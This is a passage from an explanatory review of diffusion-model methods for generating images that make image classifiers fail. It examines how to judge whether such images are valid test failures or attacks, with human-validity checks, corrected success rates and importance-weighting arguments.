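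The study does not cover the other 852 classes or a further test on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breed photographs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and similar breeds as targets, 35.7% of NatADiff's pictures in that test fooled a ViT whose gradients it had not used, compared with 16.8% for plain guidance. Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff generalises well to fine-grained datasets. But the breeds are so similar that, for some of the additional "errors", the ViT could be correctly naming the breed shown.

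### Checks by the researchers themselves

*SD-NAE* reports a success rate of 43.5%, counting only misclassified pictures that still show the intended class. This rate looks low next to the 99% reported for attacks that count every misclassified picture.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues were harsher, judging nearly half of the pictures from *SD-NAE* and AdvDiffuser invalid. This may be partly because they used many more classes. They were also judging competitors of their own method, so independent assessors would have been more convincing.

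The human ratings in *SCOOTER* concern only how real a picture looks, not which class it shows.

### Valid pictures that keep their class

In software testing, a test generator is a program that creates inputs to make a classifier fail. For each failure, researchers in this field ask separately whether the picture is a valid input and whether its label is still the one the generator started with. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the domain's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, so a crudely edited picture of a dog is valid for an animal classifier as long as people can see that it is an animal.

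That study compared five generators on MNIST, house numbers and ImageNet, with 220 human assessors. None of the generators used a diffusion model. All five produced some valid failures, but they didn't always preserve the label. Automatic validators, not the assessors, judged 84% of all inputs valid.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for each task, with GANs and with variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older and simpler kind of generator. Its search for misclassified pictures used no classifier gradients. The search started from random noise that produced a correctly classified picture or, for the VAEs, from an encoded photograph. It made 25 slightly altered copies of this starting point, kept those that brought the classifier closest to an error, and then combined and altered them again. It stopped at the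 first misclassified picture or after 250 rounds.

The researchers ran the search with a small initial change and with one ten times larger. Two assessors on Mechanical Turk then looked at each misclassified picture, and 364 people took part in all. For digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, assessors chose one of ten classes or rejected the picture. For ImageNet, where the study covered only teddy bears and pizzas, they could choose the intended class, one of eight classes that the classifier often predicted, "another real-world object" or "no real-world objects".

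The table gives percentages of all misclassified pictures, with the small change first and the large change second. The last three columns include only valid pictures that still show the intended class.

| Task | Diffusion, valid | Diffusion, valid and class kept | GAN, valid and class kept | VAE, valid and class kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% / 40% | 14% / 14% | 63% / 44% | 50% / 36% |
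| House numbers | 39% / 23% | 23% / 4% | 14% / 18% | 21% / 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% / 62% | 37% / 43% | 9% / 7% | 16% / 10% |
| Teddy bear | 92% / 94% | 45% / 53% | 27% / 27% | 64% / 64% |
| Pizza | 99% / 100% | 92% / 86% | 41% / 44% | 84% / 60% |

Most of the diffusion figures are based on 66 to 95 pictures. Some of the others are based on very few, such as four for the VAE on MNIST with the small change and 14 for the VAE's teddy bears.

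The diffusion model preserved the class far better than the GAN on photographs, but not on MNIST. The difference between teddy bears and pizzas is almost as striking, because the search method and the attacked classifier were the same for both. Results may vary as much between classes when only an average is given, such as NatADiff's 91% over 148 classes.

High validity on ImageNet is weak evidence that people still saw the original class, because "another real-world object" counts as valid. For example, a teddy bear that had turned into a cushion would be valid. The standard for digits was much stricter, because the picture had to show one of ten symbols.

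The 14% on MNIST is hard to reconcile with AdvDiff's 90% unless the generator matters a great deal. AdvDiff used a plain DDPM for its digits, whereas the benchmark adapted Stable Diffusion, which was trained on colour pictures. The benchmark also weakened the prompt's influence by using a guidance scale of 1.4 during the search, down from 3.5 at the start. Some pictures may have lost their class because of the weaker prompt rather than the search's changes to the noise.

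The benchmark also applies a stricter rule than the studies of AdvDiff and NatADiff. It counts a picture as valid only if both assessors agree, and it keeps disagreements in the total. If two people judge independently and each accepts 91% of the pictures, they both accept the same picture only 83% of the time. By the same reasoning, the 53% for the teddy bears would correspond to each person accepting about 73%. People tend to have trouble with the same pictures, so the true adjustment is smaller.

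The researchers found no clear evidence that larger changes make the pictures less valid or less likely to keep their class. Most of the table fits this finding, but the diffusion model's figure for house numbers fell from 15 of 66 pictures to 4 of 95, which is unlikely to be due to chance. These photographs often include neighbouring digits, so a picture can have more than one plausible answer.

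Edits made through text prompts can carry a much lower risk of changing the class people see. DILLEMA, a test generator that edits photographs this way, scored 99.7% in a human check. It uses no classifier gradients and does not push the picture towards a wrong class.

### Correcting a success rate for changed classes

Let $S$ be the attack success rate, and let $F$ be the share of successful pictures in which people no longer see the intended class. The share of all generated pictures that fool the classifier and still show the intended class is then

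$$S_{\text{corrected}}=S\,(1-F).$$

If an attack on pictures of lemons succeeds 95% of the time, and people find that 20% of the successful pictures no longer show a lemon, the corrected rate is 76%. Pictures with both a lemon and a tennis ball need a separate count, since including or excluding them can change the result considerably.

The next table applies the formula to the MNIST success rates in Dai and colleagues, with $F=10.2\%$ for AdvDiff and 42.5% for the GAN attack. C&W, a perturbation attack named after Carlini and Wagner, needs no correction because its changes were too small to alter the digit.

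| Attack | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5, adversarially trained | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, reported | 94.2% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| AdvDiff, corrected | 84.6% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 77.7% |
| GAN attack, reported | 88.5% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 75.1% |
| GAN attack, corrected | 50.9% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| C&W | 100% | 68.6% | 100% | 64.5% |

The correction widens AdvDiff's lead over the GAN attack on LeNet-5 from 5.7 points to 33.7. Dai and colleagues argue that unrestricted attacks do better than perturbations against adversarially trained classifiers. After correction this still holds for AdvDiff, but the GAN attack falls well below C&W, a perturbation attack. If AdvDiff's flip rate were at the top of its confidence interval, it would succeed about 70% of the time against the adversarially trained LeNet-5, barely more than C&W.

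These corrected rates depend on several assumptions:

- The 50 pictures are a fair sample of the successful ones. Dai and colleagues don't say which classifier they were made to fool.
- One flip rate applies to all four classifiers. This is doubtful, because gradients from adversarially trained classifiers tend to add visible features of the target class. AdvDiff may therefore flip more digits against those classifiers, and the correction would then be too small.
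- The participants' marks capture every loss of the intended class. Any illegible digits that they left unmarked would lower the corrected rates further.

The formula also removes some real errors. If an image meant to show a lemon shows a tennis ball instead, and the classifier calls it an orange, the classifier is still wrong. The corrected rate excludes this error because it counts only failures on the intended class.

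Often people judge a sample of all the generated pictures, not just the successful ones. If $G$ is the share of all pictures that have lost the intended class, the exact corrected rate is unknown but has limits:

$$\max(0,\,S-G)\;\le\;S_{\text{corrected}}\;\le\;\min(S,\,1-G).$$

The lower limit applies if every changed picture was counted as a success, and the upper limit applies if as few as possible were. If $G$ is 9%, NatADiff's 99.3% success rate against ResNet-50 with similar targets falls to between 90.3% and 91.0%, so the choice of limit makes little difference. It makes much more difference for transfer. ViT-H misclassified 36.8% of the pictures with random targets, and the corrected figure could be anywhere from 27.8% to 36.8%.

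The lower end is more realistic for ViT-H, since an accurate classifier will usually recognise whatever the picture has become. Multiplying 36.8% by 0.91 gives 33.5%, but this assumes that changed pictures are no more common among ViT-H's apparent errors than among all the pictures. The 9% is also nearly as large as NatADiff's 11-point lead over plain guidance on ViT-H, so changed classes could explain most of that lead if plain guidance changes the class of hardly any pictures. The user study didn't test whether it does. The 9% comes from selected classes and combines both kinds of target, so these limits are approximate.

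With the large initial change, the diffusion model in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* produced a misclassified picture from every starting point in all five tasks, so its ordinary success rate would be 100% in each. Corrected by the assessors' strict rule, the rates are 14%, 4%, 43%, 53% and 86% (the second figures in the table above).

None of this correction requires knowing why a picture has the wrong class. Deciding how much of the damage the steering caused does, and for that the researcher needs unsteered pictures from the same prompts. If people reject a share $F_0$ of those and a share $F$ of the steered ones, steering has spoiled roughly

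$$\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

of the pictures that would otherwise have been right. With the 3.95% error rate measured for unsteered pictures in the previous section and NatADiff's 9%, this comes to about 5%. The two figures come from different classes and different assessors, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a good part of the 9% could be ordinary generator error.

### How well automatic validators agree with people

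Paying people to check every picture is expensive, so software testers have tried to automate the checking. Most automatic validators accept a picture if it resembles the classifier's training data. Some measure how accurately a VAE can reconstruct it. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, two validators of this kind agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. They had trouble with complex photographs, and with simple pictures that looked unlike the training data but were clear to people.

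In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues instead used human judgments to train an existing image classifier to predict whether people would call a failure-causing picture valid. It agreed with people on 98.0% of MNIST pictures, 85.9% of house numbers and 96.1% of ImageNet pictures. The language model GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, agreed with them on 78.2%, 75.2% and 92.2% without being given any examples.

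The high ImageNet figures are less impressive than they seem because the test used only pizzas and people considered most of the pictures valid, so a program that accepted everything would also score well. When Maryam and colleagues tested DeepNaqqal on pictures from a GAN whose output they had left out of its training, its accuracy was 77.3%. Two very different validators also scored exactly 77.3% on those pictures, probably because all three accepted every picture and 77.3% of the pictures were valid. Maryam and colleagues also discarded pictures on which the two assessors disagreed, which removed many of the hard cases.

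DeepNaqqal wasn't tested on pictures from diffusion models. More importantly, DeepNaqqal predicts only whether a picture belongs to the domain, so it would accept a picture of a lemon that had been changed into a realistic tennis ball. A second classifier could check the class, but if it relied on the same shortcuts as the attacked one, it would mistake the attacked classifier's error for a real change of class in the picture.

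## Valid test failure or unrestricted attack

If people see a lemon in a picture and the classifier outputs "tennis ball", the classifier has made an error. A tester wants to learn from such an error how the classifier will fail in ordinary use, while an attacker wants to get one picture past one system. A picture can be useful to one and useless to the other, so valid test failures and unrestricted attacks need separate criteria.

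### What each verdict requires

A test failure is valid only if the input belongs to the classifier's domain (domain validity) and keeps its original label (label preservation). *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* compares domain validity to the input checks in ordinary software. A square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number, but an animal classifier has no such check, so it will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. That mistake is not evidence of how well the classifier recognises animals.

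Label preservation gives the tester a correct answer to compare with the classifier's output, but the requirement is slightly stricter than necessary. *SD-NAE* points out that an image meant to show broccoli may show something else and still reveal a real error, if the classifier misidentifies what it does show. A tester can keep such an image only after people have relabeled it.

For a safety argument, the input must also be able to occur in use. Tiny changes to individual pixels rarely arise unless a camera malfunctions, so *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* describes them as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. The same applies to a generated lemon with a hidden pattern. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, not a product, so the tester first has to name a system, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises fruit, to define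 what counts as "in use".

An attack needs an adversary who can submit the picture and a human who would see the intended class, but the picture doesn't have to be typical or likely. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever the input looks like.

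Safety standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system can't cope with low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios. Images from guided diffusion could help with this if they show scenes that a vehicle might encounter. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover an image that only an attacker would produce. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this safety work to AI components in vehicles, including the risk from their wrong outputs.

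The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025 that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attempts to mislead a trained model with crafted inputs come under "evasion". To classify an image made by guided diffusion under this scheme, a researcher has to say who the attacker is and what access they have, which can't be determined from a success rate alone.

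### The case for calling them useful tests

Ordinary test sets can have the same gaps as the training data. *SD-NAE* gives the example of cows, which often stand on grass in both training and test photographs. A classifier that outputs "cow" for any green background will do well on such a test. Searching real photographs for images that a classifier gets wrong, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ImageNet-A, finds only those already in the collection. A generator can create such images on demand, including ones that make the classifier confuse a chosen pair of classes.

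Unlike a found photograph, a generated failure can also be compared with the picture it started from. Every *SD-NAE* run started from a picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a tester can look at what changed between the two. The changes included colour, background, viewing angle and pose, which also vary in real photographs.

It may not matter much that an optimiser found the error. Gilmer and colleagues, quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019), conclude that errors found this way "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They criticise researchers for presenting small perturbations as a security problem and recommend treating much of this work as a way to improve machine learning in general.

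Wang and Cullina also argue that an outside auditor often can't see a system's gradients or probabilities, only whether it accepts or rejects a picture. Their method, AdvDiffEdit, needs roughly 1,000 such decisions per photograph. Its edits against ResNet-50 also fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, so the weaknesses they exploit aren't specific to ResNet-50. Two older accept-or-reject attacks that change pixels reached only 8.2% and 7.1%, even with 20,000 and 5,000 queries.

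That something could be a shared weakness or a change in what the photographs show. AdvDiffEdit succeeds mainly when it may change a lot. Wang and Cullina set a ceiling on how far the method could noise the photograph before denoising it again:

| Ceiling, as a share of the full noising process | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 72.4% |
| 60% | 93.7% |

They warn that starting with more noise tends to change the picture's meaning and make it look worse. Yet they measure success against the photograph's original label and don't report checking which class people see in the altered image. The audit therefore produces good candidates for test failures, but a person still has to check which class each one shows.

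### The case for calling them attacks

An attacker needs only one usable picture, so pictures that lose their intended class are a minor nuisance. Collins and colleagues note that an adversary could inspect the pictures by hand before using any. If only one NatADiff picture in 100 both fooled the system and still looked right, finding one would take just under three hours on average, at 103 seconds per picture. That 1% rate could be adequate for an attacker even though it would look like a failure in a research paper.

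Existing defences also give limited protection. Dai and colleagues tested eight, including purification, adversarial training and methods that randomly alter the input. On average, AutoAttack succeeded 30.7% of the time, targeted AdvDiff 36.8% and untargeted AdvDiff 68.9%. The classifiers might have misclassified some of the successful untargeted images even without steering. That would be a flaw in a scientific comparison, but it wouldn't matter to an attacker.

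How dangerous this is depends on what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Diffusion methods that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can detect | No example given here by a diffusion attack | DiffAttack, if its changes are small enough |
| A given picture with any changes that keep its content | Pirated video of a boxing match | DiffAttack, ObjectAdv, AdvDiffEdit |
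| Anything that looks real to a human | Innocent-sounding audio that controls a voice assistant | AdvDiff, NatADiff |
| Anything with the required content | A picture of a cat, but of no particular cat | AdvDiff, NatADiff, SD-NAE |
| Anything at all | Static that unlocks a device | No need for a diffusion model |

Naturalness may matter little to an attacker. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that detects copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to work, so they put up with cropping or a large added border. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates already use such tricks, including filming a television screen. The pirate would gain nothing from an excellent FID or from staying close to the original video.

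Naturalness matters when someone who might object sees the image. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security motive to describe at least one convincing example of the situation they study. Dai and colleagues describe the threat mostly in general terms, as images that evade defences and are hard even for experts to detect. A more specific case would be a website whose filter rejects certain images. A user who wants to post any image of a banned object could generate one with AdvDiff, but posting a particular photograph would require a method like DiffAttack.

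The attacker also needs a way to deliver the image to the classifier. A website accepts files, so a hidden pattern can reach the classifier intact. A car's camera only receives light from the street, so an attacker would have to print the picture, and the pattern would still have to work after printing and at the camera's distance and angle. Access to the classifier can be a problem too. AdvDiff needs the classifier's gradients or a surrogate from which the attack transfers, and a service might notice the 1,000 queries that AdvDiffEdit makes for one photograph.

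A patient attacker who will accept any wrong answer may hardly need steering. In the VENOM study, ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unsteered pictures, after the researchers had dropped the class names that caused the most trouble. If those errors were spread evenly, an attacker who drew five unsteered pictures would have an 81% chance of getting at least one that ResNet-50 misclassified. The real chance is lower, because the errors cluster in particular classes and some of the pictures show the wrong object. Steering helps more when the attacker wants one specific wrong answer or faces a better classifier.

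### The case for neither, until people have checked

Someone has to look at a guided image to determine its true class before a classifier's error on it can be reported. This applies to attacks as well as tests. For example, if guidance turns a pirated image of a boxing match into an image of a tennis match, a classifier that labels it as tennis has not been fooled.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that includes this check. Defenders submit a classifier that must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers can see its code and parameters and may submit any picture, however they made it. A single picture breaks the defence if every human judge agrees that it unambiguously shows one of the two classes and the classifier confidently outputs the other. Defenders can appeal the judges' decision.

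Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in any picture. They exclude images that are ambiguous or hard to make out. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) gives the example of a bird riding a bicycle. An attack success rate can count this kind of image, which contains both classes, as a success.

The contest is also stricter than the diffusion papers because it lets a classifier decline to answer, provided it gets at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right. The ImageNet classifiers in the diffusion studies must always name a class. If such a classifier gives tennis ball a probability of 30% and lemon 29%, the attack counts as a full success, whereas a defender in the contest could have the classifier abstain.

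Requiring all the judges to agree also excludes good pictures. If each of five judges independently accepted 95% of the good pictures, all five would accept only about 77% of them. This hardly matters in the contest, where the attacker can submit another picture. It matters more to a tester who wants to count failures, because the excluded pictures are probably the difficult ones, and a deployed system will have to classify difficult pictures too.

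This third position is the most convincing rule for naming individual pictures. In about 9% of the human judgements of NatADiff's pictures, the intended class was missing, and that share can be far higher among the apparent failures of a good classifier. But the objection no longer applies once people have confirmed that a picture shows the intended class. It is also no reason to stop generating pictures, since both testers and attackers can discard the bad ones.

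### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

Discarding pictures is harmless when the aim is to find examples of failure, but not when it is to estimate how often the classifier fails. A failure rate is defined over a population of pictures, such as everything a checkout camera will photograph in a year, whereas an attack success rate measures how well a search works.

The search settings alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. When Collins and colleagues raised NatADiff's guidance scale from 20 to 200, its success rate against the same ResNet-50 model rose from 38% to 96%.

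Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. NatADiff gets up to five attempts per picture, and *SD-NAE* counts a run as successful if the picture from any of its 20 optimisation steps fools the classifier. If each attempt independently had a 45% chance of success, about 95% of runs with five attempts would succeed.

Even with perfect steering, the success rate would not measure how often the classifier fails. Dai and colleagues describe the pictures they want as samples from $p(x\mid y,\,f(x)\neq y)$, the distribution of pictures of class $y$ that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect sampler for this distribution would succeed 100% of the time, whether the classifier fails on one lemon in ten or one in a million.

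In principle, a tester can recover the failure rate by weighting the pictures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the unsteered generator draws picture $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the steered one does, and $F$ the set of failures. Then

$$P_p(F)=\sum_{x\in F}p(x)=\sum_{x\in F}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the picture's weight, and it corrects for how much more often steering produces that picture. Suppose failures have a probability of 0.001 under the unsteered generator and steering finds them in 95% of runs. If steering makes all failures more common by the same factor, each one must have a weight of

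$$\frac{0.001}{0.95}\approx0.00105.$$

A thousand steered runs would give 950 failures. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing that sum by the thousand runs recovers the failure rate of 0.001.

In practice, steering favours some failures over others. In this invented example, the same total of 0.001 consists of two kinds of failure:

| Failure | Probability without steering | Share of steered runs | Weight |
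|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon in deep shadow | 0.0009 | 5% | 0.018 |
| Lemon with felt-like skin | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00011 |

Felt-like lemons make up 95% of the failures that the steered search finds but only 10% of those that the generator produces on its own. A developer who fixed only this failure would leave 90% of the generator's unsteered failures in place. Weighting corrects this imbalance, but it can't recover failures that the steered search never reaches.

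### Why the weights are hard to compute

A diffusion model draws pictures without calculating how probable each one is. For a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, there is a way around this. Each step is a Gaussian, so a program can compare the probability of the whole sequence of steps with and without the pushes. If $\delta_t$ is the push at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the step and $z_t$ the random noise, the weight $w$ of the run satisfies

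$$\log w=-\sum_t\left(\frac{\delta_t\cdot z_t}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

Let $E$ be the sum of $\|\delta_t\|^2/\sigma_t^2$ over all steps, which measures the total push relative to the noise. If the pushes are fixed in advance, $\log w$ has a mean of $-E/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt E$. In the one-number example used to explain AdvDiff, nine pushes of 0.14 against noise of 0.2 give an $E$ of about 4.4. A run whose $\log w$ is one standard deviation above the mean then has about eight times the median weight, which is manageable. With $E=100$, the factor is about 22,000. A few runs with large weights would then determine the estimate, and another thousand runs could give a very different one.

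Even this calculation is difficult for the published ImageNet attacks. Most use DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, so there are no step probabilities to compare. The tester would have to find the starting noise from which the unsteered sampler would produce the same image, then work out how much each sampler stretches or compresses the surrounding space over as many as 200 steps.

AdvDiff then alters the starting noise between passes, and NatADiff restarts with stronger guidance when an attempt fails. Both steps change $q(x)$ again. The tester also can't use the formula that motivates the guidance as $q(x)$, because a guided sampler doesn't follow it.

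A simpler way to estimate the generator's failure rate is to sample without steering. At a failure rate of 0.001, a tester would need about 3,000 unsteered pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 100,000 pictures, they would see about 100 failures and could estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. People would have to check the apparent failures and some of the apparent successes, because the generator sometimes draws the wrong object.

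### Why the generator is not the operating environment

Correct weights would still only give the failure rate on the generator's pictures. To estimate the failure rate at a supermarket checkout, the tester would need a second weight for each picture, based on how often the checkout camera captures it relative to how often the generator produces it. Nobody has a formula for how often the camera captures a given picture.

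The generated images could differ greatly from those the classifier receives in use. Stable Diffusion may tend to generate lemons in good light and near the centre of the picture, while a checkout camera photographs them in plastic bags and half covered by a hand. If the generator never produces a lemon in a bag, no weighting of its images can test how the classifier handles one. The mix of classes also matters. The ImageNet experiments include classes such as sharks and snowploughs, while a shop may sell hundreds of lemons for every quince.

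Real photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree. ResNet-50 misclassified 5.3% of the photographs in the tests by Collins and colleagues, but 24.0% in the larger ImageNet comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of ResNet-50, but the choice of photographs probably explains much of the gap, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which pictures it covers.

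Steered pictures can still help testers form hypotheses about where a classifier fails. If the pictures suggest that it fails on lemons in deep shadow, for example, a tester can photograph lemons in shadow at a real checkout and measure the error rate.

### Training on the failures

If steered pictures reveal real weaknesses, training on them should make the classifier better. In Dai and colleagues' retraining test on MNIST, this helped only partly against AdvDiff itself. The table adds the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits and under PGD:

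| Training | Ordinary digits | Under PGD | Under AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| With AdvDiff pictures | 99.2% | 16.8% | about 32% |
| With PGD pictures | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Training on AdvDiff pictures reduced AdvDiff's successes by about a quarter and gave some protection against PGD, which was not used in the training. It also did not lower accuracy on ordinary digits, while training on PGD pictures lowered it by 3.8 points. This is good evidence that the AdvDiff pictures contain something useful for a classifier to learn.

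The result is disappointing for security, because the attack still succeeds about two times in three. One reason is that the attacker can always draw new starting noise. Gilmer and colleagues' analysis suggests another. A defender has a great advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect the attacker's pictures and train on them. But an attacker using AdvDiff moves second, and can use the retrained classifier's gradients to look for whatever weaknesses remain.

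The error rate on ordinary digits, which is more relevant to a tester, fell from 1.0% to 0.8%, or from about 100 to about 80 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. A difference that small could easily come from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the retraining fixed errors that would occur in use.

Flipped digits may have worsened the results. If they were as common in the training set as in the user study (10.2%), about 1,000 of the 10,000 AdvDiff training pictures had the wrong label. Flips also limit the score under attack, since even a perfect classifier would disagree with the intended class about 10% of the time. Checking the pictures for flips before training would be an easy improvement.

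### Sorting three pictures

The criteria lead to different verdicts on three pictures that steering could plausibly produce. The first is a generated lemon with a pattern too faint to see. The second shows a school bus beside a snowbank, which resembles one of the real errors from ImageNet-A. The third came from the prompt "lemon" but shows a tennis ball.

| Picture | People see | Classifier outputs | Could occur in use | Test failure | Attack |
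|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon with hidden pattern | lemon | tennis ball | no | yes, but not for a safety argument | yes, if the adversary can upload the file |
| Bus beside a snowbank | school bus | snowplough | yes | yes | yes, if the adversary can submit it |
| Tennis ball from a lemon prompt | tennis ball | tennis ball | yes | no | no |

The lemon image is in the domain and its correct label is still "lemon", so it is a valid failure in a robustness test. It shouldn't count as evidence in a safety argument for a checkout camera, because real lemons don't have patterns designed to fool ResNet-50. Uploading the image to a website that classifies user images would be a straightforward attack.

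The bus picture is useful to a tester because school buses do drive past snowbanks. It could support a safety argument about a vehicle's camera by showing that the failure can happen, but testers would need real photographs of buses in snow to estimate how often. As an attack on that camera it is far-fetched, since the adversary would have to park a bus in the snow, but an adversary who wanted to get a picture of a bus past an online filter could upload it directly.

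The tennis ball picture meets neither criterion because the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier had called it an orange, people could relabel the picture as a tennis ball, and it would become a valid test failure for that class. It still wouldn't help an attacker who needed a picture of a lemon.
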